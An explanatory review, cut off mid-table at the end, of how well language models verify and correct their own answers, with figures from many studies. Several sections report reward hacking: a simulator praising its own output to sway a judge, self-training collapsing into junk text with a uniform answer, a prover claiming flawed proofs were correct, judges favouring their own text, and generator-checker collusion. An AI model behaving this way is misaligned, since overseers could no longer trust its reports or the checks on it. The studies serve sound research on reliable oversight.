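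A right answer is easy to confirm when the answer itself shows that it is correct, as in the logic puzzles and Sudoku grids among the nine tasks that Lu and colleagues used. Answers to factual questions can't be checked this way. A model that has wrongly learned that the Euphrates flows through Baghdad will make the same mistake when it checks its answer, because it has nothing else to test the answer against.

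The results of Lu and colleagues fit this distinction. Filtering answers through a checker helped more on Sudoku, the logic puzzles and two collections of mathematics problems than on general knowledge, common sense and science questions. Lu and colleagues also list multiplying two grids of numbers among the tasks without a shortcut for checking. The random-column test described earlier is such a shortcut, but a model has to know it and think of using it.

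### A worked example of shared errors

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. Twelve of the errors come from false beliefs that the model still holds when it checks, and eight are slips, such as a dropped minus sign. When the model checks its own answers, it rejects 10% of the errors from false beliefs, 75% of the slips and 5% of the right answers. An outside checker that doesn't share the false beliefs rejects 75% of all the errors and 5% of the right answers.

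| | Answers | Accepted by the model itself | Accepted by the outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong because of a false belief | 12 | 10.8 | 3 |
| Wrong because of a slip | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Share right | 80% | 86% | 94% |

Acceptance by the model has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 3.8 for acceptance by the outside checker. The two are equally good at catching slips and equally likely to accept right answers, so the difference comes entirely from *shared errors*, mistakes that a checker accepts because it would make them too.

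More self-checks would not close the gap. If the model judged each answer three times and kept only those that passed every time, almost all the slips would disappear, but about nine of the twelve errors from false beliefs would remain. The share of right answers among those it kept would rise to 89%, but the model would reject 11 right answers instead of 4. This calculation overstates the benefit of repetition, because it assumes that the three verdicts are independent, and a model that holds a false belief will tend to repeat it.

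An outside checker has misconceptions too, but they do harm only where the generator shares them. So a checker can be useful without knowing more than the generator, as long as it makes different mistakes.

### Own, related and unrelated checkers

Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each of 21 models judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families. The checkers reasoned before each verdict. The researchers compared the verifier gain, which is how much accuracy rises when the checker filters the answers.

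The gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. For 12 of the models, the researchers also measured how similar each pair's solutions were in meaning. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

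Shared errors would produce this result, but the comparison is not quite fair to self-verification. When a strong model checks its own answers, the mistakes tend to be hard to spot, while its average for other families includes weak models' more obvious mistakes. A strong model also has less room to improve. The strict checker described earlier, which adds 17 points to a model that is right 80% of the time, would add only 4 to one that is right 95% of the time. A cleaner test would have the model that wrote the answers and an unrelated model of equal ability check the same answers.

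Another flaw probably has the opposite effect, making unrelated checkers look less useful than they are. Lu and colleagues counted the DeepSeek models in their study as unrelated to the Qwen models, although DeepSeek had made them by further training Qwen models. Some of the "unrelated" checkers therefore probably shared errors with the generator.

### The probability of "True"

The simplest form of self-verification is to show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to the word "True". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced this measure and found that it could help predict whether an answer was right. But it takes extra computation, so it is worth using only if it improves on a signal the model already produces when it answers, the probability it assigns to the text of the answer.

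*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions. Two common measures combine the probabilities of an option's tokens into one number. The total likelihood multiplies them, and the per-token likelihood takes their geometric mean so that long options are not at a disadvantage. For example, an option with one token of probability 0.2 has a higher total likelihood than an option with three tokens of probability 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.18. The longer option has the higher per-token likelihood, 0.56 compared with 0.2.

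The table gives the AUROC of each signal for five small open models. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite a common misconception.

| Model | ARC: per-token likelihood | ARC: total likelihood | ARC: "True" | TruthfulQA: per-token likelihood | TruthfulQA: total likelihood | TruthfulQA: "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
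| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

Asking for a verdict worked best for three of the five models on the science questions, but it did worse than the total likelihood for every model on the misconceptions. TinyLlama usually gave a higher probability of "True" to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Shared errors would explain the difference, but Phalod notes that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

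The difference matters for a system that may decline to answer. If Qwen2.5 7B had to keep its error rate to 10%, it could answer 46% of the science questions by using its probability of "True" to decide which to answer, compared with 33% by using total likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% using the probability of "True" and 12% using total likelihood.

The method probably exaggerates the benefit on science questions. A program, rather than the model, picked each answer by taking the option with the highest per-token likelihood, which was often a poor choice, and then asked the model about it. A low probability of "True" may sometimes have meant only that the model would have chosen another option. The total likelihood is also not strictly comparable, because Phalod scored it on the options with the highest total likelihood.

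The DeepSeek model's poor results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general. The selected answers were right on only 28% of the science questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the model had to give its verdict in one word without any reasoning.

### Choosing among 200 attempts

Self-verification has produced much better results when researchers used much more computation. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, wrote 200 solutions to each problem and judged each one up to 50 times. The method chose the solution with the highest average score. If the top three solutions scored within five percentage points of each other but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs, looking for where they diverged and deciding which was right at that point.

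| Method | AIME, 15 problems | MATH, 500 problems | LiveBench mathematics, 200 problems | LiveBench reasoning, 140 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Highest average score | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Highest score, with close candidates compared | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Each number comes from a single run, so the differences on AIME could easily be luck. On LiveBench reasoning, the gain over choosing the most common answer was 22 problems out of 140, which is less likely to be luck.

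The problem about triples shows how scoring can beat voting. Of the model's 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. When the same model scored the solutions, it gave the one with 601 an average score of 0.98, while every solution with the answer 1 scored below 0.36.

Comparing candidates made the largest difference on MATH. Without comparisons, self-verification did slightly worse there than picking the most common answer, because the model gave high scores to too many solutions, with the top three averaging nearly 90%. Zhao and colleagues point out that language models often overlook a mistake unless they are told where it is, and that two solutions that disagree narrow down where to look.

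Zhao and colleagues found that having more candidate solutions also made the model's checking more accurate. On problems where at least one candidate was correct, the model chose correctly more often as the number of candidates grew, even though each additional wrong solution was another chance to choose wrongly. Their explanation is that a correct answer can come with a sloppy argument, and a larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution that is well argued.

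The way a solution is written affects how well the model can judge it. In one test, the model rewrote each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs before judging it. The test covered 120 solutions to six AIME problems and 1,080 solutions to 54 hard problems from MATH.

| Method of checking | AIME: right rejected | AIME: wrong accepted | MATH: right rejected | MATH: wrong accepted |
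|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite first | 7% | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| No rewriting | 11% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Check parts of the solution separately | 11% | 14% | 19% | 23% |

Rewriting answers in a more formal arrangement nearly doubled the likelihood ratio of an acceptance on AIME, from about 7 to 13, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only six problems. On MATH, rewriting made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step helps a model find an answer, while the more formal arrangement makes the answer easier to check.

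The model's success at choosing among 200 solutions does not show that a user can rely on its verdict on a single answer, and the same is true of the judge that picked the best of 16 proofs. The full procedure was also expensive. It cost about $650 per AIME problem at the prices of the time, or $200 if the model discarded the weakest solutions after ten checks. The model also sometimes chose a wrong answer when at least one of its attempts was right. On MATH, the 200 attempts included a right answer for 99% of the problems, and the model picked a right answer for 93%.

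### Agreement between repeated samples

*Self-consistency*, an older use of repeated samples, picks the most common answer. A user can also treat the degree of agreement as a measure of confidence, without asking the model for a verdict. This works well against slips, because accidental mistakes tend to lead to different answers, but badly against a false belief, which leads to the same wrong answer every time. In the problem about triples, a larger sample would only have made the wrong answer more certain to be the most common.

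Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared agreement with verdicts on the task of turning questions into SQL database queries. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 questions. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as one written by a person. The most common query was correct for 45% of the questions, and the table shows how well different signals separated those questions from the rest.

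| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| How many of the eight queries return the same result | 0.613 |
| How probable the model finds the text of the query | 0.669 |
| How many of the eight queries are identical | 0.675 |
| Verdict by GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the queries | 0.724 |
| Verdict by GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Verdict by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

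GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts were modestly more informative than agreement between its queries (the 95% interval for the advantage is 0.004 to 0.090). On a second collection of questions, the advantage was about the same size but could have been due to chance. The verdicts can help because the model has both the question and the query as input and may detect a mismatch, such as a query that calculates a total when the question calls for a percentage.

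Agreement was least useful on the simpler queries, where its AUROC was 0.638, compared with 0.755 for GPT-4o's verdicts. Richardson explains that GPT-4o-mini's answers to these queries were often unanimous and wrong.

The first row shows the limits of a tool, since running a query doesn't help the checker judge whether it is correct if wrong queries run without errors just as right ones do.

All the checkers in this experiment judged the same queries, which avoids one of the problems with Lu and colleagues' averages. GPT-4o comes from the same company as the generator and did almost as well as Claude, so the greater ability of both models may have mattered more than who made them. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and their scores were only moderately correlated (0.43), so they apparently caught different mistakes. Richardson does not report results for two OpenAI checkers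 combined, which would show how much of the improvement came from using checkers from different developers rather than from averaging any two checkers' scores.

### Self-correction

A model that can detect a mistake might be able to fix it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued against this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied *intrinsic* self-correction, in which the model reviews its answer without outside feedback.

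Self-correction is harder than self-verification because the model has to find a better answer, and because it can replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 questions. If a review fixes 20% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers, it gains four and loses four, so its score stays at 80. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix, so spoiling a smaller share of its right answers is enough to cancel the gain. At 94% accuracy, a model that fixes one error in six gains nothing if it also spoils just over 1% of its right answers.

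*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports similar figures. DeepSeek solved 94% of a set of 500 arithmetic problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the older GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would fit the idea that mostly false beliefs remain once a model stops making slips. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and fixed about five, so the difference between the models could be chance. Li also found that the models were worse at correcting an error when told where it was, which conflicts with earlier work, cited by Zhao and colleagues, in which models could correct errors once they knew the location.

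In Richardson's experiment, GPT-4o-mini had one round to review and revise its queries. The share of correct queries rose from 45.1% to 46.8%. The model then reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of its queries.

Results are more encouraging for errors that the model did not make itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from mistakes planted in the middle of their reasoning. However, a planted mistake resembles a slip, because it conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written. Recovering from one is therefore not evidence that a model can correct its own false beliefs.

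### What reasoning models changed

Many models released since late 2024 check their work while they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Such phrases are a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

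This may be why a separate round of self-verification did so little for the newer models. In the worked example, if the model catches and corrects six of its eight slips while still answering, it is right on 86 questions, and 12 of the remaining 14 errors come from false beliefs. A further self-check with the same rates as before raises the share of right answers to only 88%, a gain of two points instead of six. The outside checker still raises it to 96%.

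Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The trained models solved more problems and rejected fewer right answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. The gain from checking their own answers fell, while the gain from checking answers from other model families rose. Reasoning training therefore seems to have made the models better checkers in general, but left them making errors that they were less able to detect.

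A small test by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that reasoning models are better checkers. They gave other models, with little instruction, right and wrong solutions by Gemini 1.5 Pro that had been hard to judge in their main experiment.

| Checker | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 1.2 |
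| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 43.5% | 1.7 |
| o1-preview | 100% | 31.2% | 3.2 |

The last two models reason at length before they answer. Even o1-preview accepted almost a third of the wrong solutions. None of the five models judged its own work, and all of them are now old, so the numbers are no guide to current models.

### Does a model favour its own text?

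A model might also accept its own wrong answers because they are its own, which researchers call *self-preference*. Self-preference is easy to confuse with a shared error, since both lead the model to accept more of its own mistakes than an outside checker would.

An experiment could separate the effect of sharing an error from the effect of favouring one's own text by testing a model on another model's answers that contain the same mistakes as its own. Suppose a model accepts 64% of its own wrong answers, 40% of another model's wrong answers to the same questions, and 62% of the other model's wrong answers when the mistakes are exactly the same. Then 22 points of the 24-point gap between its own answers and the other model's come from sharing the error, and 2 come from favouring its own text.

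Early studies did not make this separation, and some did not even account for the quality of the responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may give its own responses higher scores because they are better. The paper uses a reference judgment as the score each response deserves and subtracts it from the judge's score.

Even when a model chooses its own answer over one known to be better, the reason may not be self-preference, because a question that the model answered wrongly is probably one that it finds hard to judge, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore ran each comparison twice. The judge first chose between its own inferior answer and a better one, and then between another model's inferior answer to the same question and the better one. They counted only the difference between the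 two results as self-preference. These results are for the general requests in the AlpacaEval collection, where other models had decided which answer was better.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
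| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

The smallest model was almost guessing, so its apparent bias disappeared. The larger Qwen models chose their own inferior answers less often, but a growing share of the remaining errors was specific to their own answers. Across nine datasets and 16 models, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were no longer statistically significant under this test. The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertain judging, but its abstract uses the same figure to mean something different.

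This control removes the effect of hard questions, but not the effect of errors the judge shares with its own answer. The other model's answer was also inferior, but it did not necessarily contain the same mistake. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering.

The same ambiguity affects a result for a more recent model in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). In that study, models judged whether responses met requirements that a program could also check. For requirements that a response had failed, the study divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own responses by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

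| Judge | Instructions such as "no commas" | Programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 |

GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. For the simple instructions, most of the 12 judges had a ratio close to 1, meaning they missed failures in their own answers about as often as in those of unrelated models. Only two had ratios that differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. This suggests that favouritism is not the main cause, since it would probably affect both tasks similarly. A model is also more likely to repeat its error when judging if it misread a programming problem than if it overlooked a comma. If GPT-5 misunderstands what a program should do, it will write the wrong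 program and then judge it by the same misunderstanding.

The number 20 is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on the programming tests, so it rarely missed a failure in other models' programs, and dividing by that small number gives a large ratio. The 177 problems had about 32 tests each, and one misjudged program can fail many of them. Pombal and colleagues calculated the margin of error as if each test were a separate observation, which probably makes it too narrow.

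The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from changing only the label. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models rate selections instead of written text, so that style could not reveal who had made them. When the judges did not know the source, self-preference disappeared. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had really made them. The selections were of equal quality, so a shared error can't explain the difference.

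A user can avoid this effect by not telling the model whose answer it is judging. With ordinary text, the model may still recognize its own style, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to this ability. Self-preference was also more severe when judges chose between two responses than when they assessed each one separately. Hiding the author does not help with shared errors, which call for a checker that has different knowledge or a tool. A majority vote of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Such a vote can reduce both self-preference and shared errors, since the other judges did not write the answer and have not learned all the same misconceptions.

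## Can a model be trained to judge its own answers truthfully?

Developers could train a model to judge its own answers instead of using several outside judges. The simplest reward, given whenever the model's verdict agrees with its answer, fails because the model can maximize it by approving every answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Accepting all 100 answers is less discerning than accepting 57 of the right ones and only 10 of the 40 wrong ones.

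| Verdicts | Reward for agreeing with its own answers | Reward for agreeing with an answer key | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 60 | 1 |
| Accepts 57 right and 10 wrong | 67 | 87 | 3.8 |

Training a model to agree with its own answers would therefore make its verdicts uninformative. The verdicts become informative only if something other than the answer and the verdict determines which answers are right. Using two models doesn't solve this if both are rewarded for agreeing. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), a paper on self-training, warns that a generator and a checker tend to fall into "tacit cooperation".

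A separate judge helps only if the generator can't sway it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to simulate how software responds to commands and used another model to score its output. The trained model learned to praise its own work in that output, for example by stating that an operation had succeeded. *Qwen-AgentWorld* countered this by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence.

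### Rewarding the most common answer

Agreement between repeated attempts is a more promising reward, because the most common answer is often right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every attempt that gave the most common answer. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new competition problems was about the same as when it was trained with an answer key.

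On the third collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned the highest possible reward because its answers always agreed with each other. Shafayat and colleagues note that developers can stop training before the collapse by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems, but this again requires an answer key.

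Even without a collapse of this kind, a wrong answer can get the highest reward. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and another wrong answer 20% of the time. If the reward is the chance that another attempt agrees, the three answers get rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.38, so training makes the first answer more likely and the right one less likely.

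Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse this process for a single problem in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. In their simplified model, training almost always settles on the answer that was most likely at the start, unless something keeps the model trying other answers. They also prove that encouraging all answers equally doesn't change which answers are more likely than others. This can keep the right answer among the model's attempts, but can't make it the most common one if a wrong answer started out ahead.

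In a test on MATH-500, a small model received a bonus for rare answers. The bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. The extra right answers are useful only to someone who has another way to recognize them.

### The consensus game

A language model can give inconsistent answers when asked in different ways. It may write "Nairobi" when asked where Barack Obama was born, yet judge "Honolulu" correct when asked about each city. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to reconcile the two kinds of answer without retraining the model.

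The game has a generator, a checker and a fixed list of candidate answers. A coin toss determines whether the generator should give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator picks a candidate, and the checker, which has not seen the toss, guesses whether the generator was meant to answer correctly. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

Nothing in these rules refers to the true answer. If the generator picks "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect, and the checker labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect, both players earn the full reward. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium.

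Jacob and colleagues therefore penalize both players for moving away from their starting beliefs, which come from the language model. For the generator, they compare how probable each candidate is after the prompts "Answer:" and "Incorrect Answer:". For the checker, they ask the model whether each candidate is correct. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Each player calculates how often the other has agreed with each possible choice, averaged over all rounds so far.
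2. Each player shifts its probabilities towards the choices with more agreement, while the penalty pulls them back towards the starting beliefs.
3. After 5,000 rounds, the procedure ranks the candidates by the final probabilities of either player.

Let g(y | v) be the generator's probability of picking candidate y after instruction v, and d(v | y) the checker's probability of guessing v after seeing y. When the probabilities settle, they satisfy

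g(y | v) ∝ g₁(y | v) × exp(d(v | y) / 2λ),

d(v | y) ∝ d₁(v | y) × exp(g(y | v) / 2λ),

where g₁ and d₁ are the starting beliefs and λ is the strength of the penalty. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a candidate that the other player fully supports gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over one that it fully opposes.

The table shows the results of these equations for the two cities, assuming for simplicity that each player treats "incorrect" as the mirror image of "correct". Each number is a probability in favour of Honolulu, the right answer.

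| Starting beliefs | Generator, start | Checker, start | Generator, end | Checker, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the generator leans towards Nairobi | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Both lean towards Nairobi | 0.40 | 0.40 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

In the first case, the checker's stronger belief corrects the generator. In the second, a slight shared preference for the wrong city becomes near certainty, although neither player has received new information about Obama. Even in the first case, a penalty of this strength does not remove the false equilibrium, and the procedure reaches the right answer because it starts closer to that answer.

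### The Bayesian decoding game

*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) changes the consensus game so that the players agree faster. Its *Bayesian decoding game* rewards the players for ranking the candidates in the same order and penalizes them for the largest gap between their probabilities. Each player responds to the other's latest probabilities instead of their average over all rounds. The game stops when the two rankings match and the remaining gap is small.

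With n candidates, this game has n! equilibria, one for each order the players could agree on. A question with four options has 24, and the right answer comes first in only six of them. The proof that the game converges shows only that the players approach agreement, so whether they reach a good ranking depends on their starting beliefs, as in the consensus game.

The table compares the accuracy of both games with that of simpler ways of using the same 2023 LLaMA models. The "contrast" column shows the accuracy of ranking candidates by the generator's initial scores, before any game is played. RACE-High is a set of reading questions from school exams.

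| Questions | Model size (parameters) | Ask for the answer | Contrast of two prompts | Ask for a verdict | Consensus game | Bayesian decoding game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 billion | 30.4% | 30.5% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 40.5% |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7 billion | 47.3% | 56.5% | 42.7% | 58.3% | 59.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 13 billion | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
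| RACE-High | 7 billion | 46.4% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| RACE-High | 13 billion | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% | 60.3% |

Both games usually beat the simpler methods, but much of the improvement on ARC-Challenge and RACE-High comes from the contrast between the two prompts. For the smaller model on ARC-Challenge, the consensus game scores 11 points higher than simply asking for an answer, and the contrast accounts for 9.2 of those points. On grade-school arithmetic, the consensus game did about as well as a majority vote.

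The game can also lower a model's score. On 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless replies, the larger model scored 69.2% when asked for verdicts and 61.1% after the game. Different penalty settings raised the score to 70.6%, but choosing between them requires questions with known answers.

Zhang and colleagues add a second stage to find *specious* answers, which they describe as answers that both players wrongly accept. This stage labels the upper half of the agreed ranking correct and the lower half incorrect, then combines each candidate's score with a separate measure of how clearly the candidate answers the question. As the weight on clarity increases, some candidates near the middle may move from one half to the other, and the method marks these as specious.

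This finds answers that the players were unsure about. If both players confidently share a misconception, the false answer will rank at the top, far from the line, and the method will treat it as valid.

### Training on known answers

With an answer key, a verdict earns a reward only if it is right, which removes the problem of agreement. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers. The model then judged a selection of its own answers and earned a reward when its verdict matched the mark.

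The selection contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving everything earned only half of the maximum reward.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models only to solve the problems. They then tested how accurately each model judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model size (parameters) | Original model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
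|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model a lot, but for the largest model it raised accuracy less than a percentage point more than training to solve did. These figures are overall accuracies, so they do not measure how often the models accepted wrong solutions.

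The models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The last column is for models that alternated between the two kinds of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
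| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating raised the average score by 0.9 to 2.5 points compared with training to solve, though scores did not improve on every set of problems. It also takes extra computation. The models trained to judge wrote much shorter solutions, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve.

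Chen and colleagues attribute these results to better detection of errors during reasoning. They planted mistakes in unfinished solutions to 1,545 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve. Training a model to judge may also help in a simpler way, by giving it practice at solving. Model checkers often solve the problem again, and *S²R* (2025), an earlier study of training models to check themselves, found that they do so even when told not to.

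The verdicts became slightly more useful for choosing between answers. Adding the smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the version trained only to solve problems, adding verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs can't be graded against an answer key, and a correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used expert grades instead. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0.

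The researchers then trained a checker to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's grade. If the expert gave grade s and the checker predicted s′, the checker earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|. A checker could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by predicting the right grade, even if it invented the faults it listed.

To close it, experts also graded the checker's reports, and the researchers trained a second checker on those grades. This *meta-verifier* assesses whether the reported faults exist and justify the predicted grade. The researchers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second checker's score for its report. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the predicted grades. However, the second checker also supplied these quality scores, so part of the rise may reflect reports that fit its scoring better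 without being more accurate.

The generator had a similar weakness before it was trained to assess itself. When asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the checker could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the accuracy of its self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

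Here s is the checker's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the quality of its self-assessment. The table assumes that m is 1.

| Checker's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming that the proof is complete. A good proof still earns the most, so the reward doesn't favor writing a bad one just to grade it accurately.

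The second row shows a limit of this reward. If the checker misses a minor error and gives the proof full marks, the generator receives 0.88 for reporting the error and 1.00 for not reporting it. The reward trains the generator to agree with the checker, which matches honest reporting only when the checker is right.

The self-grade is also a poor measure of confidence. Its reward depends on the absolute difference between the two grades, not the squared difference used in the Brier score, so the generator maximizes its expected reward by giving itself full marks whenever it estimates their probability at more than 50%.

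### Replacing the human grades

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the grading. They ran the checker several times on each proof and used the second checker to confirm any faults the first one reported. If the second checker confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no check found a real fault, the proof received full marks. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

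This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

Repeated checking can catch faults that the checker sometimes detects, but not a kind of gap that it always misses. A proof with such a gap receives full marks, and the next round of training teaches the checker that such proofs are correct. Shared errors can enter the training data this way, even though people assigned the first grades.

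### How well the finished model did

For the hardest problems, one finished model both wrote and checked the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed every check. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
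|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human participant. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified the real faults in the others. This is good evidence that its verdicts were informative, since people graded the proofs independently of the model's checks. But the contests had only 24 problems, and the result depended on thousands of checks per problem. It does not show how often the model approves a flawed proof when it grades its own work once.

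Other results relied on the model's own checker. On 91 problems as hard as those in a Chinese school competition, this checker gave DeepSeekMath-V2 higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because its training rewarded proofs that the checker approved. The checker also scored proofs of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It gave well above average scores to the proofs that the generator had graded highest among its own, so the generator's grades at least predicted the checker's.

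### Does the skill carry over?

The methods differ in what they use to decide which answers count as right.

| Method | What anchors the verdicts | What the anchor can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
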